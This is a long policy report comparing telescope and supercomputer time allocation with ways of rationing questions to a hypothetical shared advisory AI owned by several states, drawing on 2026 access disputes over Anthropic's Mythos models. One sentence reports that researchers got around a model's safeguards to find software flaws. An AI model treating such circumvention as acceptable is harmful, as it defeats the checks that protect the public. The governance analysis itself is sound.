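# Telescope and supercomputer time allocation as a model for rationing questions to a shared advisory AI

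## Why questions to a shared advisor would have to be rationed

Scientists ask for far more time on large telescopes and supercomputers than is available. Observatories and computing centres therefore have experts rank competing applications, then allocate hours until none are left. Several countries often own such a machine together, so the rules must also set each country's share. These institutions have revised their rules for decades and have published a good deal about the results. If several states jointly owned an AI that could answer questions better than any human expert, they would have to decide whose questions it should answer. Nobody has faced that problem yet, but the experience of observatories and computing centres may help.

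In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this type of AI an oracle, meaning a question-answering system. He distinguishes it from a "genie", which carries out commands, and a "sovereign", which pursues broad aims on its own. An oracle might take questions in ordinary language and reply in text. Bostrom thinks people could contain such a system more easily than one that acts in the world, but he warns that it could still give great power to whoever operates it. This is one reason states might prefer to own an oracle together.

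The shared advisor is a hypothetical oracle owned by several states. A ministry, laboratory or hospital in a member state would submit a request, and a successful request would win a question slot, which covers one question and a fixed amount of computing and of human time to check the answer. This report assumes that members would want more slots than the advisor could offer, since otherwise there would be no need to ration them.

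### Where the scarcity comes from

Hard questions use a lot of computing. Current AI models work through a problem in text before they answer, and they tend to do better on difficult problems when they can write more. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of a word. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a product page from the US company Anthropic, lists a starting price of $8 per million tokens the user enters and $40 per million the model writes. At that rate, a question on which the model writes 500 million tokens would cost $20,000, though the underlying cost of the computing may be quite different. Capacity can also run short whatever the price. In spring 2026 the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give more organisations its strongest model, and one of its stated worries was whether the company had enough computing power.

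Someone also has to check that an answer is right before a government acts on it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave roughly 50 organisations access, through Project Glasswing, to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding software security flaws. By early June those partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, an average of about 200 each. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and patching the flaws that such models find.

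How much work it takes to check an answer depends on the question. Bostrom points out that some answers are hard to find but easy to verify. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, for example, but no such test exists for advice on whether to close a border during an epidemic. AI can take over part of the checking, and many Glasswing partners already use the model to write patches. But according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), a human must still approve every patch in Anthropic's own code-scanning product.

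Owners may also let a model answer fewer questions than it could. According to the same announcement, the risk is highest when users have direct access to a model and can steer it towards harmful ends, so Anthropic planned for customers of some security tools to receive only a finished product, such as a patch or an alert, without being able to question the model themselves. The owners of a shared advisor would have another reason to limit questions, since one member might ask about another's weaknesses.

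A short formula shows how these limits interact. Let *C* be the computing available in a year and *c* the computing that one question needs. Let *H* be the hours that human checkers can work and *h* the hours that one answer takes to check. Let *L* be the cap that the owners choose. The number of question slots in a year is then

*N* = min(*C*/*c*, *H*/*h*, *L*).

Suppose, with invented figures, that the owners spend $200 million a year on computing and each question costs $20,000. That budget would pay for 10,000 questions a year. If 400 checkers each work 1,600 hours a year and each answer takes 160 hours to check, they can check 4,000 answers a year. With a cap of 5,000 questions, the advisor could still take only 4,000, because checking is the tightest limit.

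Cheaper computing would not necessarily end the scarcity. In the example, a tenfold fall in the cost of computing would pay for 100,000 questions, but the number of slots would stay at 4,000 because the checkers could not clear more answers. If the owners then halved the checking time, the checkers could clear 8,000, but the cap of 5,000 would become the limit. Members might also spend the savings on bigger budgets for each question. Claude Mythos 5.2 is a real model that money alone does not buy. Its price is public, but Anthropic offers it only to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists.

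A better version of the objection is that competitors could catch up. Anthropic predicted in June 2026 that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. If other companies soon had advisors of similar ability, the owners of the shared advisor could take most of their questions elsewhere, and rationing would matter only for the questions it still answered better. The hypothetical therefore has to assume that the advisor keeps its lead for some time.

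### Access to Claude Mythos in 2026

Mythos is a recent case in which many governments wanted to use the same AI but had no agreed rule for deciding who could. It is not a shared advisor, though, because no group of states owns it.

At first Anthropic chose the users. On 2 June 2026 it announced that about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries, would join Project Glasswing once they met its security requirements. It picked organisations where a breach of their software would cause catastrophic harm, and for most of them it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The Next Web reported that euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several EU states had already demanded access after learning that Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks use. Anthropic then agreed to admit ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

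Ten days later, on 12 June, the US government barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using two new Anthropic models, effective immediately. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5 again went to a small group of partners, while Claude Fable 5 was a version with stronger safeguards for general use. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic later tested weaker models and found that they could identify the same flaws. Anthropic is an interested party, but if it is right, the government shut down access over a capability that was already widely available.

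On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, at first only to a group of more than 100 "trusted" US organisations, many of them Fortune 500 companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Albergotti and Smith (2026), in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, add that the group included government agencies. On 30 June the government lifted the controls altogether. In return, Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the power to reimpose the restrictions, a power some European lawmakers called a "kill switch".

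Meanwhile, the allies had been asking for access. At a summit in mid-June, delegates from the G7 group of rich democracies discussed an exemption for a limited number of "trusted partners", which diplomats told Reuters might be countries or companies (*G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026). An assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates told Axios that the country wanted strategic partners to help set the controls (*Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026).

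These talks produced no public rule. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had begun deciding which companies and other bodies could use the newest models, but a White House official denied that it approves releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The administration completed a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, with terms for the government's own early access. In August, Axios reported that only participating companies would see the framework (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). It was unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner.

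ENISA got Mythos 5 in September, five months after Anthropic first announced Mythos and more than three months after the company agreed in principle to share it. The agency had OpenAI's comparable model, GPT-6 Astra, within about a week of its release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. While ENISA waited for Mythos, 30 members of the European Parliament called for access, and a parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a hearing, which the company declined. The European Commission has not said whether the pressure made any difference. ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, and an insider said that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, did not have it either.

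In late September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until US officials had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the reason as "Because they're American companies". The companies raised no objection, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). The White House reversed its position about two weeks later, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). The UK institute has since tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, as it describes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). Other organisations that want Mythos 5.2 now apply through Anthropic's verification programmes.

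*The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (Chatham House, 2026) argues that such unpredictable decisions weaken the trust and shared evidence that countries would need in a common crisis. But US officials feared that military and intelligence agencies in China and Russia would misuse the models, which gave them reason to act before they had worked out a rule. The case is also an imperfect guide to a shared advisor, because Washington was restricting a US company's product, to which the allies had no legal claim. Joint owners would have a claim, but they would still need a procedure for deciding who gets the next slot.

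### How observatories and computing centres award time

An observatory usually invites proposals for telescope time once or twice a year. Each team explains in a few pages what it wants to observe, why, with which instrument and for how many hours. Staff check that the telescope can make the observation. A time allocation committee of outside experts then grades and ranks the proposals, and the observatory goes down the list until the hours run out. At the most popular telescopes, most proposals fail. The director normally makes the final award and keeps some discretionary time for events that cannot wait, such as an exploding star. If several countries own the telescope, each may have a share of the time and rank its own astronomers' proposals.

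Computing centres ration their supercomputers twice, first when they award time and again when jobs queue to run. They award time in node-hours, where one node-hour is one of the supercomputer's many linked computers running for an hour. A research team has to show that its project is worthwhile and that its software runs efficiently on the machine. Reviewers score the requests, and a successful team gets an account to draw on, typically for a year. Each job the team submits then joins a queue, and scheduling software selects which job starts next and deducts the time from the account. Many centres use fair-share scheduling, which lowers a user's priority as their recent use rises above their share.

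Neither procedure would work unchanged for a shared advisor, partly because members can copy an answer but not an hour of telescope time. Still, both show that a worked-out rule includes someone to judge requests, a way to count what each user has had, and a provision for urgent cases.

### Plans for international AI projects

Several authors have proposed that states build advanced AI together. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, 2023) proposes a single institution with a worldwide monopoly on developing advanced AI. Its members would share the benefits equitably, but the paper does not specify how many questions each could ask or whose would take priority. Various plans for a large public AI laboratory, labelled "CERN for AI" after the European particle physics laboratory, deal mainly with research, funding and computing power, and much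 less with who would get to use a finished system.

The closest thing to a rule comes from Intelsat, the organisation through which states jointly owned a network of communications satellites from 1964. The research group Forethought proposed it as a template in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Under the agreements that took effect in 1973, a member's investment share followed its use of the satellites, so a member that used more also paid more and gained voting power. This divided costs by use but did not settle whose request should wait when capacity ran short, and Intelsat could relieve a shortage by launching another satellite. None of these proposals specifies how members would divide the use of a shared AI when demand exceeds capacity.

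Techzine reports a narrower effort in the EU, where the Commission and ENISA are drafting a blueprint for structured access to advanced models, with a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. The blueprint concerns models that companies own, so it too leaves open how to divide access to a jointly owned one.

### Three tests for a rule

Any rule for dividing question slots can be judged on its fairness, its resistance to gaming and its speed in an emergency.

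Fairness has at least three meanings here, and they conflict. Members could divide the slots equally, in proportion to what each member pays, or according to where an answer would do the most good. Suppose three members pay 70, 20 and 10 per cent of the costs and have 90 slots to divide. Equal division gives each of them 30, and division by contribution gives them 63, 18 and 9. Division by need might give most of the slots to the smallest payer if it has an epidemic to deal with. Anthropic's choice of Glasswing partners in June came close to division by need, since it considered how many people an attack would harm. The order ten days later went by nationality, which fits none of the three. A single rule seems unlikely to satisfy all three, so members would have to agree on which matters more or how to mix them.

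Resistance to gaming concerns what members could gain by being dishonest. They might exaggerate how much computing a question needs, split one large question into several small ones, or mark down a rival's request when they review it. A rule is strategy-proof if no participant gains by misreporting its needs or judgements. This standard is demanding, so a rule that falls short of it should be judged by how much a member could gain and whether the others would notice. Even a strategy-proof rule can fail if a powerful member can pressure the operator into setting it aside. That power may come from a large contribution, many skilled applicants or political leverage over the other members. The White House's request to hold models back from British testers worked this way for about two weeks.

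Speed in an emergency is the time from an urgent request to an answer that people have checked well enough to act on. An annual competition would be useless in the first week of a pandemic. The delay before anyone may ask also counts. ENISA waited months for one model and about a week for another of a similar kind. Stopping access can be much quicker. On 12 June, a single order led to every user of Mythos 5 losing access. Speed also makes the previous test harder to meet, because a rule that lets urgent requests jump the queue gives every member a reason to call its own request urgent.

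## How a question differs from an hour on a telescope

Observatories and computing centres wrote their rules for machine time. A question to the hypothetical shared advisor would differ from an hour of that time in several ways, and which rules the advisor's owners could borrow depends on these differences. Answers can be shared, which makes rationing easier. Most of the other differences make it harder, often because a question reveals more about the state asking it than a request to observe a galaxy reveals about an astronomer.

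### Answers can be copied

An hour of telescope time used on one galaxy cannot be used on another, but any number of astronomers can download the data. Similarly, members would have to ration questions to the advisor, but they could pass each answer to everyone with almost no effort.

Astronomers have long argued about how soon to share data. The usual compromise is an exclusive access period, during which only the team that requested an observation can use the data. On the James Webb Space Telescope the default is 12 months, according to *JWST Key Policies* from the Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI), which runs Webb's science operations. Programmes of more than 130 hours have no exclusive period unless the team argues for one. Observations whose data become public at once received 2,275 hours, or 28 per cent of the total, in Cycle 5, the round of awards for the year from July 2026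 (Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz, *JWST Cycle 5 Proposal Selection*, 2026).

Astronomers make heavy use of data collected by other teams. In *The Impact of the MAST Data Archive* (2025), Shaw, Novacescu and colleagues found that within a decade of Hubble's launch, papers by people outside the original observing teams outnumbered the teams' own. They put the current ratio at more than three to one, though a more cautious passage in the same paper supports only a ratio above two to one. Most papers from the Spitzer space telescope also drew at least partly on other teams' data, according to *Spitzer Publication Statistics* (2022), and 71 per cent of the data from Spitzer's later, "warm" years had no period of exclusive access.

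Sharing would also save question slots. Suppose three members plan 30 questions each, and 10 of the 30 are the same for all three. If they ask separately, they use 90 slots to get 70 different answers, so sharing would free 20 slots. Webb has a similar rule against observing the same target in the same way again without a scientific reason.

The case for a head start is that good questions take work. Eilat Glikman, an astronomer at Middlebury College, estimates that she spent two full weeks writing her first successful Hubble proposal, according to WRKF's *What's the fairest way to share cosmic views* (2023). She worries that without exclusive access, people with more time and resources would regularly publish first from data that others had won. Members of a shared advisor could have the same complaint. A small health ministry might ask a good question about a drug, and a richer member's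 industry might profit from the answer before the ministry could use it. And if every answer went to everyone immediately, a member could save its own slots and wait for others to ask.

It is unclear how long a head start needs to be. Hubble cut its maximum head start from 12 months to 6 in 2017, over strong objections from astronomers, and Shaw and colleagues found no discernible effect on how soon a programme's first paper appeared. But half of the recent programmes took more than about 1.6 years to produce one, longer than either period, so the result is weak evidence about having no head start at all. Webb's largest programmes are better evidence, because they get no exclusive period by default. Teams still requested about 11 hours for each hour awarded in that class, against 10 to 14 in the smaller classes. The prospect of immediate release does not seem to have put them off, though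 teams that need so much time have few alternatives.

Joint owners could therefore start with a rule that every answer goes to all members after a few months, with exceptions for members that can justify them. This rule would suit a question about crop disease, but not one that a state does not want others to know it has asked.

### Questions reveal plans

Reviewers must read a request to judge it. Suppose a finance ministry asks how its banks would cope if the country left a currency union. Anyone who reads the request learns that the government is considering leaving, even if the answer is kept secret. If the news gets out, depositors may start moving their money before the advisor has answered.

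Astronomers' nearest equivalent is the fear of being scooped, which means someone else publishes their result first. This can happen without anyone seeing a proposal or the data. In July 2005 a team led by Mike Brown at Caltech had found, but not yet announced, a large object beyond Neptune, now called Haumea. The team had used its code name in conference abstracts. According to Caltech's *The electronic trail of the discovery of 2003 EL61*, someone at a Spanish institute then found public logs showing where a telescope in Chile had pointed to observe the object. One night's position would have been of little use, but positions from several nights were enough to work out where the object would be at any time. The next day astronomers at the same institute reported discovering it. The leader of the Spanish team later admitted looking at the logs but denied wrongdoing, saying his team had been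 checking whether the object was one it had already found in its own older images. Under either account, people outside the first team could learn from routine telescope records something that team was keeping quiet.

Classified computing offers a partial answer. Three US nuclear weapons laboratories (Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia) share supercomputers for secret work. *Capability Compute System Scheduling Governance Model* (Ang, Carnes and colleagues, 2006) had a joint committee of nine, three from each laboratory, review everyone's proposals. Its replacement, *Advanced Technology System Scheduling Governance Model* (Ang, Carnes and colleagues, 2015), gives each laboratory a third of the machine. Each laboratory ranks its own projects internally and sends only a recommended list to a joint executive committee for approval. The work runs in six-month campaigns, which continue on Livermore's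 El Capitan. That machine moved to a classified network in 2025 and was in the 21st campaign in March 2026 (Gonsiorowski, *LC User Meeting*, 2026).

The 2015 document gives priority-setting and simplicity as its aims, and does not mention keeping secrets from the other laboratories. All three work for the same government, so they have less to fear from one another than states would. Still, a similar rule would let a member of the shared advisor keep its reasoning, and the questions it decided not to ask, private. The rule would not hide everything, since the laboratories' executive committee still sees the list of projects, and monthly reports show how much time each has used.

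More sensitive work may need its own machine. The US Defense Department's computing programme pays for small on-site systems for critical projects that cannot use its shared centres, for instance because they are classified above secret, according to DoD HPCMP's *Dedicated HPC Project Investments*. Similarly, by August 2025 Los Alamos was running OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network, according to the Department of Energy's *Learn more about Supercomputers*. The owners of a shared advisor could likewise let each member question a sealed copy, with its own cleared staff to check the answers. The other members would see only how much the copy had been used. Even that could reveal something, since a defence ministry that used half its yearly allocation in a week would attract attention, so the owners might publish totals only once a year.

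But if members keep their questions secret from each other, they cannot compare the questions' merits or notice when several of them are asking the same thing. A committee that ranks requests would work best for questions members are willing to show, and fixed member shares would work best for the rest.

### When reviewers have a stake in the answer

Astronomers compete for hours and credit, but one team's discovery seldom harms another team in any other way. Some answers from a shared advisor would help one member *because* they harmed another. If a member asks for the lowest price at which its neighbour would sell gas, the neighbour loses whatever the member saves by knowing the answer. A reviewer from the neighbouring state has good reason to mark the request down, however well written it is, and a reviewer from another country that buys the same gas has a reason to mark it up.

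Observatories already deal with conflicts of interest. Webb's organisers consider them when assigning proposals, and the ALMA observatory in Chile has applicants rank one another's requests, with safeguards. A large observatory can usually find reviewers with little to gain or lose from a particular proposal. But if five states owned the advisor and one asked about trade within the group, there might be no neutral reviewer. The nine reviewers at the weapons laboratories also judged their rivals' work, but their instructions were to represent a national programme that all three laboratories served, and states have no equivalent.

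Most questions would probably not be like this. Members would benefit from each other's questions about earthquakes or cancer, and some answers that look like weapons would help the target if it heard them first. For example, a flaw in a neighbour's power-grid software is dangerous if only the asker knows about it, but the neighbour could repair the flaw if it knew. The owners could require that the target be told before anyone else.

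It would not work for the gas price, because the answer harms the neighbour as soon as the buyer has it. The owners might have to bar questions about how to bargain against another member, or at least keep them out of any pool for which members compete. They would also need a way to identify such questions. The affected member knows most about the likely harm but has a motive to exaggerate it, so letting that member object in writing might be safer than letting it score the request.

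### What a question slot contains

An hour is the same length for everyone, but questions have no natural size. "How should we prepare for an influenza pandemic?" could contain fifty questions, on vaccines, hospital beds, school closures and so on. If the owners only counted questions, members would learn to write long ones.

The invented figures used earlier were $20,000 in computing and 160 hours of human checking for each question. If the advisor answered all fifty parts to that standard, the request would count as one question but use $1 million of computing and 8,000 hours of checking, which is a full year's work for five checkers.

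This is why a question slot needs a fixed budget of computing, *c*, and checking hours, *h*. If a request has *k* parts, each part gets on average *c*/*k* of computing and *h*/*k* of checking. With fifty parts, each gets $400 of computing and 3.2 hours of checking. A member can still ask a sprawling question, but the answers will be shallower, so nobody has to decide where one question ends and the next begins.

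The slot needs limits on both computing and checking time. If the owners capped only the computing, a member could ask questions that need little computing but are very slow to check, and everyone else's answers would wait behind them. Supercomputing centres also ration more than one resource.

Follow-ups have to fit in the budget too. The first answer to a hard question often shows that the question was badly put, or that it depends on an assumption that needs testing. The weapons laboratories allow for this by approving a package of work rather than a single calculation. Ang and colleagues describe a series of runs that build up to a major one, and smaller runs that test the result's sensitivity. A member of the shared advisor could use 60 per cent of its slot on the first answer and keep $8,000 of computing and 64 hours of checking for follow-ups on the same subject.

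Observations have no natural size either. One may take an hour and another two hundred, so observatories count the time used. Webb's size classes include overheads, the time the telescope needs for an observation beyond collecting the data. Questions still differ, because astronomers can usually calculate beforehand how long they need to observe a target of known brightness, while it is much harder to predict how long an answer will take to check before anyone has seen it. Some slots would run out before the checking was done. The checkers could then hand over what they had verified, mark the rest as unchecked, and let the member use another slot if it wanted them to finish.

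### Comparing a vaccine question with a trade question

Specialists in the same branch of astronomy disagree about individual proposals, but they share a rough idea of what a good one looks like. (The section on Hubble and Webb covers how panels compare different fields.) Requests to a shared advisor would have much less in common. One state might ask which vaccine to develop, another how to change its fishing tariffs, and a third whether an old dam is safe. An expert on one of these questions could not say how good the others are. Economists have methods for putting lives and incomes on one scale, but states would disagree about how much weight to give each.

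The US Defense Department avoids much of this problem by first dividing the time among its services and agencies. In 2024 the Air Force, Navy and Army each had 30 per cent of the time on its shared supercomputers, and the defence agencies had the remaining 10 per cent (Slonaker, 2024, *DoD High Performance Computing Modernization Program Update*). *DOD's lessons in managing the computational workload* (Davis, 2008) describes an earlier version of the system. The services and agencies awarded 70 per cent of the capacity to about 600 projects a year according to their own priorities, so nobody had to decide whether a ship design mattered more than an aircraft design. The other 30 per cent went to about 40 very large projects.

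The people responsible for each service's hours could also trade them. They would not need a common scale of merit, as long as each preferred what the other had. A member facing an epidemic might give up two slots next year for one this week. But a strong member could then demand harsh terms, because it can wait and the other cannot.

Dividing the time in advance also shifts the dispute to the size of the shares, and it allows one member to use its slots on trivial questions while another runs out during an emergency. Owners could copy the 2008 split and compare requests only for slots in a common pool. Of 4,000 slots a year, 2,800 would go to members to use as they liked, and an expert committee would have the difficult job of ranking requests for the other 1,200.

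### Screening before allocation

Pointing a telescope at a star is hardly ever dangerous, but some answers from a shared advisor would be dangerous no matter who received them, such as a method for making a virus spread more easily. The advisor's owners would need to refuse such questions from every member, including the one that pays most.

Observatories screen too, mainly for fairness and feasibility. STScI disqualified 75 of the 2,930 proposals for Webb's Cycle 5 because they broke rules on matters such as page limits, formatting or anonymity. It runs automated and manual checks, staff vote on suspected violations, and the director's office makes the final decision. Much of the screening happens after proposals reach reviewers, who themselves reported 183 possible violations. The full technical review comes only after the committee has ranked the proposals. This spares staff from examining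 in detail the many proposals that will fail anyway, and little harm follows if a reviewer reads a flawed one.

A shared advisor would have to reverse the order and screen questions before reviewing them and awarding slots. A dangerous request can itself contain useful hints, so it should not circulate among reviewers from several countries. A member that had already won a slot would also press hard to use it, and refusing would look like taking something away. If screening comes first, a member's share is only a right to ask permitted questions.

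Whoever screens the questions sees all of them and can block any of them. A strong member could use safety as a pretext for stopping a rival's request. Even a sincere screener can be too strict, as the US government was in June 2026 if Anthropic's account is right. The owners could limit this power by agreeing on the forbidden subjects in advance, hiding the asker's identity from the screeners and letting a member appeal to people from other states. The identity would be hard to hide when the question is about the asker's own ports or banks.

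Screening the question alone would also miss some dangers. A harmless-looking question can produce a harmful answer, so screeners would need the power to withhold answers. Someone could split a forbidden question into ten innocent ones and send them through different ministries or members. STScI looks for near-identical proposals before reviewers get them, but the pieces of a disguised question need not resemble each other. To catch them, screeners would have to compare all members' questions, including those that states most want to keep secret.

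## Ranking by expert committee at Hubble and Webb

Most observing time on the Hubble and Webb space telescopes goes to the proposals that expert committees judge best. States that wanted to give question slots to the best questions, whoever asked them, would probably start from this system.

### A request's path through Webb's Cycle 5

A team that wanted 40 hours on Webb in Cycle 5 to study the atmosphere of a planet around another star had to apply by 15 October 2025. According to Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz, no major observatory had ever received so many proposals in one call, and 2,855 remained after STScI removed those that broke the rules. Of these, 2,568 asked for a total of 99,782 hours of observing time, and most of the others proposed research on archived data.

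Staff sorted the requests by subject and size. They moved 395 to a different field from the one applicants had chosen, so that the reviewers would know the subject. Requests for up to 20 hours went to external panels, whose 322 members graded them separately without meeting. Most requests for 20 to 130 hours went to 18 discussion panels with 191 members. Two executive committees, one for our own galaxy and one for everything beyond it, reviewed the largest requests. Including the chairs, vice-chairs and one extra member, the time allocation committee had 550 people.

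The planet request asks for 40 hours, so it goes to a discussion panel. Members first grade the requests alone. The panel then meets to discuss only the top 30 to 35 per cent, grading each again after the discussion. In February 2026 the panels did this online over four days. They also checked whether their lists as a whole neglected part of the field or included two requests that would produce much the same result.

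STScI's director, who makes the final decision, received the committee's recommendations on 5 March 2026. STScI announced the results on 13 March, almost five months after the deadline. Only 254 requests succeeded, and observers got 8,009 hours. Oversubscription, the time requested divided by the time available, was about 12.5:1 overall and 14:1 for requests of 20 to 50 hours, like the planet team's.

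Hubble's system is similar but smaller. It counts time in orbits of the Earth, which take about an hour and a half each. In 2026, STScI's *Hubble Space Telescope Call for Proposals for Cycle 34* offered up to 2,700 orbits. Hamanowicz (2026), in *HST Cycle 34*, counted 884 requests, of which 780 sought 20,487 orbits of observing time, an oversubscription of about 7.5:1. Results were due a little over three months after the April deadline. In the previous round, 151 of 800 requests succeeded, according to STScI's *HST Cycle 33* (2025).

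Peeples (2026), in *HST Cycle 34 Discussion Panelist Orientation*, told Hubble's panel members to expect 25 to 40 requests each and to allow 30 to 45 minutes per request, including written comments. That is 12 to 30 hours of work per member before the panel meets. Four or five people read each request.

The same effort would be affordable for the shared advisor. In the previous section's invented example, members compete for a common pool of 1,200 question slots a year. If they sent in twelve requests per slot, roughly Webb's ratio, reviewers would have 14,400 requests to read. Five reviewers spending 40 minutes each on every request would need 48,000 hours in total, the work of 30 full-time people for a year. The example already assumes 400 people checking answers, so the delay from reviewing requests would be a bigger problem than the cost of the reviewers.

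### Giving each field its own budget

A panel of planet experts does not have to decide whether its best request is better than the best one about black holes. Each Webb discussion panel starts with its own budget of hours. If *T* is the time available to all the panels, *R* the time requested from all of them, and *r* the time requested from one panel, that panel's budget is

*N* = *T* × *r*/*R*.

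Suppose the panels have 5,000 hours to award and the requests add up to 60,000. A panel whose requests total 4,800 hours would get 400, enough for ten requests like the planet team's. Webb's panels carefully rank requests up to twice their budget, so this panel would also rank roughly the next ten. The longer list presumably gives the director replacements if a higher-ranked request has to be dropped.

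The formula makes every field about equally competitive. But it gives more time to fields with more requests, whether or not those requests are good, and so gives astronomers a reason to submit more (a later section covers limits on requests).

Reviewers still make some comparisons between fields. Webb's executive committees have to weigh large requests on quite different subjects, and these requests won 18 per cent of the hours in Cycle 5. Hubble's reviewers grade each request separately for its impact within its own field, its impact on the rest of astronomy, and how much it needs Hubble. The budgets also don't fix each field's final share. Peeples reports in *HST Cycle 27 Proposal Selection* that work on galaxies and the gas around them made up 35 per cent of submissions in 2019 but 29 per cent of the orbits awarded, while work on populations of stars made up 13 per cent of submissions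 and 20 per cent of orbits. One likely reason is that medium and large requests drew on separate pools.

The owners of a shared advisor could set up panels for health, energy, infrastructure and so on. If 3,600 of the 14,400 requests were about health, the health panel would get 300 of the 1,200 slots. Its members could then compare one vaccine question with another and leave fishing tariffs to another panel. But a panel on dams that received six requests would get half a slot, however dangerous the dams were. Counting requests is a reasonable way to divide time between branches of astronomy, where little harm follows if a field gets too few hours one year, but it is a poor measure of how badly a country needs an answer.

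### Hiding the applicant's name

Until 2018, Hubble's reviewers knew who had written each proposal. Reid (2014), in *Gender-based Systematics in HST Proposal Selection*, found that proposals led by men succeeded more often than those led by women in every cycle from 11 to 21. Berkowitz (2021), in *Dual-anonymous peer review gains traction*, gives the overall success rates as 23.5 per cent for men and 18.6 per cent for women. In Cycles 19 to 21, the gap did not seem to depend on where a proposal came from or on how many women sat on the panel.

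STScI first tried partial changes. From Cycle 22, it removed the team leader's name from the front page, then cut first names to initials, and then listed the team alphabetically, but the gap persisted. In Cycle 25, Stefanie Johnson and Jessica Kirk, researchers advising STScI, observed the panels. Reid reports in *Hubble Cycle 26 TAC and Anonymous Peer Review* that they found no clear gender difference in the grades reviewers gave before the meeting, but the usual gap had appeared by the end. In almost half of the discussions, the panel talked about the applicants as well as the science.

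They recommended dual-anonymous review, in which applicants and reviewers do not know each other's identities, and Hubble adopted it for Cycle 26. Applicants may cite their own earlier work but must not say that it is theirs. Webb's similar rules forbid any description of the team, even a mention that the project is a student's thesis. At Hubble's panel meetings, a "leveler" could step in if the reviewers stopped discussing the science. The panel saw a statement of each team's expertise only after the final ranking. It could then flag a team that was clearly unable to do the work but could not propose a replacement. In the first round, the panels raised no such concerns about any highly ranked request.

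In that round, women had a slightly higher success rate than men for the first time in many years, with 12 of 138 requests approved (8.7 per cent) compared with 28 of 351 (8.0 per cent). If one fewer woman had succeeded, both rates would have been 8.0 per cent.

Men were ahead again in the next three cycles. *ESA Science Programme Missions* (2024), a study of requests to Europe's XMM-Newton X-ray telescope, compares Hubble's first four anonymous cycles with the four before them. Men's success rate fell from 25.1 per cent to 16.2 per cent, and women's fell from 22.2 per cent to 14.8 per cent. The gap halved, from 2.9 percentage points to 1.4, but this overstates the improvement because both rates fell. Men were 13 per cent more likely to succeed than women before the change and 9 per cent more likely afterwards. XMM-Newton's reviewers have no such anonymity rule, and men there were 10 per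 cent more likely to succeed than women over some 20 years.

Johnson and Kirk's larger analysis, *Dual-anonymization Yields Promising Results for Reducing Gender Bias* (2020), covers 15,545 requests over 16 cycles. They estimate that the gap shrank from about five percentage points to about two after STScI began hiding names. But four of the five cycles after the change used only the half-measures, so the result is weak evidence about full anonymity.

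The change for newcomers was much larger. Berkowitz reports that over the first three anonymous cycles, 30 per cent of winning requests came from people who had never led one before, up from around 5 per cent in the previous decade. The figure was still 30 per cent in Cycle 33. Some of the rise may have come from more newcomers applying, since STScI's survey of users suggested that anonymity would encourage junior astronomers to lead requests.

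Similar evidence comes from ALMA, where applicants now review one another. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026) reports that the most experienced applicants lost much of their advantage. The decline began in 2019, when ALMA shuffled the names on each request but still used ordinary panels, so anonymity is a more likely cause than the change of reviewers. First-time applicants still ranked below average.

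Hiding names seems to have helped newcomers a good deal and women a little. No observatory tested it by sending the same requests to reviewers with and without names, so nobody can say exactly how much of either change it caused.

### Could a state's identity be hidden?

A strong member of the group sharing the advisor would benefit if reviewers knew which requests were its own. Some reviewers might want to please it, and others might trust a vague question because it came from a country with famous laboratories. Thorsten Markus, who runs a NASA research programme on ice and snow, told Berkowitz that established scientists could "get away with things" that beginners could not when reviewers knew their names.

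The asker's identity would be easy to hide for some questions. Many countries might ask which of three malaria vaccines to develop, and the request need not say which country is asking. As with screening, hiding the asker would be harder for a question about a particular port, currency or river. The asker could remove the place names and describe "a port that handles 40 million tonnes a year", but a reviewer could look that up, and a vaguer description would make the answer less useful.

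Requests are harder to keep anonymous in a small group. The requests in Hubble's Cycle 34 came from 672 different team leaders. Even in astronomy, ALMA's John Carpenter told Berkowitz, it is "still obvious" in some cases who the team is. If five members shared the advisor, a reviewer who guessed at random would be right a fifth of the time, and one who knew which member had just had a drought would do much better.

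Guessing who applied matters less if reviewers are trying to be fair. NASA's reviewers said they felt freer to concentrate on the science even when they could guess the applicant. But anonymity at Hubble was meant to counter *unconscious* bias. A reviewer who wanted to help their own government, or hurt a rival, would have a strong reason to work out who was asking. A government could also tell its reviewers how to recognize its request. Observatories disqualify applicants who reveal their identity, as STScI did with five requests in Hubble's Cycle 33, but nothing in the request would show that a ministry had privately contacted a reviewer.

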